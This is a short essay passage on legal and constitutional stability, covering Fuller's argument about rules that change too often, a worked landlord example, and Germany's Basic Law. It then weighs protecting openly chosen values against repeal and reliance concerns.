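The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that rules fail as law if they change so often that people can't use them to guide their actions. A landlord with a three-day deadline might buy backup heaters for $6,000 that will last ten years and save her $1,000 a year, or $10,000 in total if the deadline stays. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the city will permanently relax the deadline and make the heaters useless, her expected savings fall to about $4,500 and she won't buy them.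 The tenants would then lose some of the deadline's benefit even in years when it didn't change.

Stability also protects people who would lose most political fights. A tenant's right to a hearing before eviction gives little protection if a council can suspend it when evictions rise. For this reason, some constitutions make a few values very hard or impossible to change. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. Its drafters adopted that rule in 1949, after the Nazi dictatorship.

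Such protection is easiest to justify for a value that legislators chose openly, meaning that they knew they were making the choice, saw at least one serious alternative and could have rejected that value when they voted. The 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre probably fails the first two tests, while the ban on charging households passes at least the first. A legislature could apply this standard by letting a choice it did not request expire unless a separate vote makes it permanent.

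Openness isn't enough, because legislatures have openly adopted discriminatory laws. There should therefore usually be some way to repeal a protected rule, even if it requires a larger majority or two votes several years apart.

Removing an unrequested choice can also hurt people who relied on it in good faith. A state might find after five years that nobody had meant to let private guards carry guns, but by then some guards would have trained for those jobs. The state could repeal the exemption with a year's notice to give them time to find other work, but the shopping centres would then keep their armed guards for another year.
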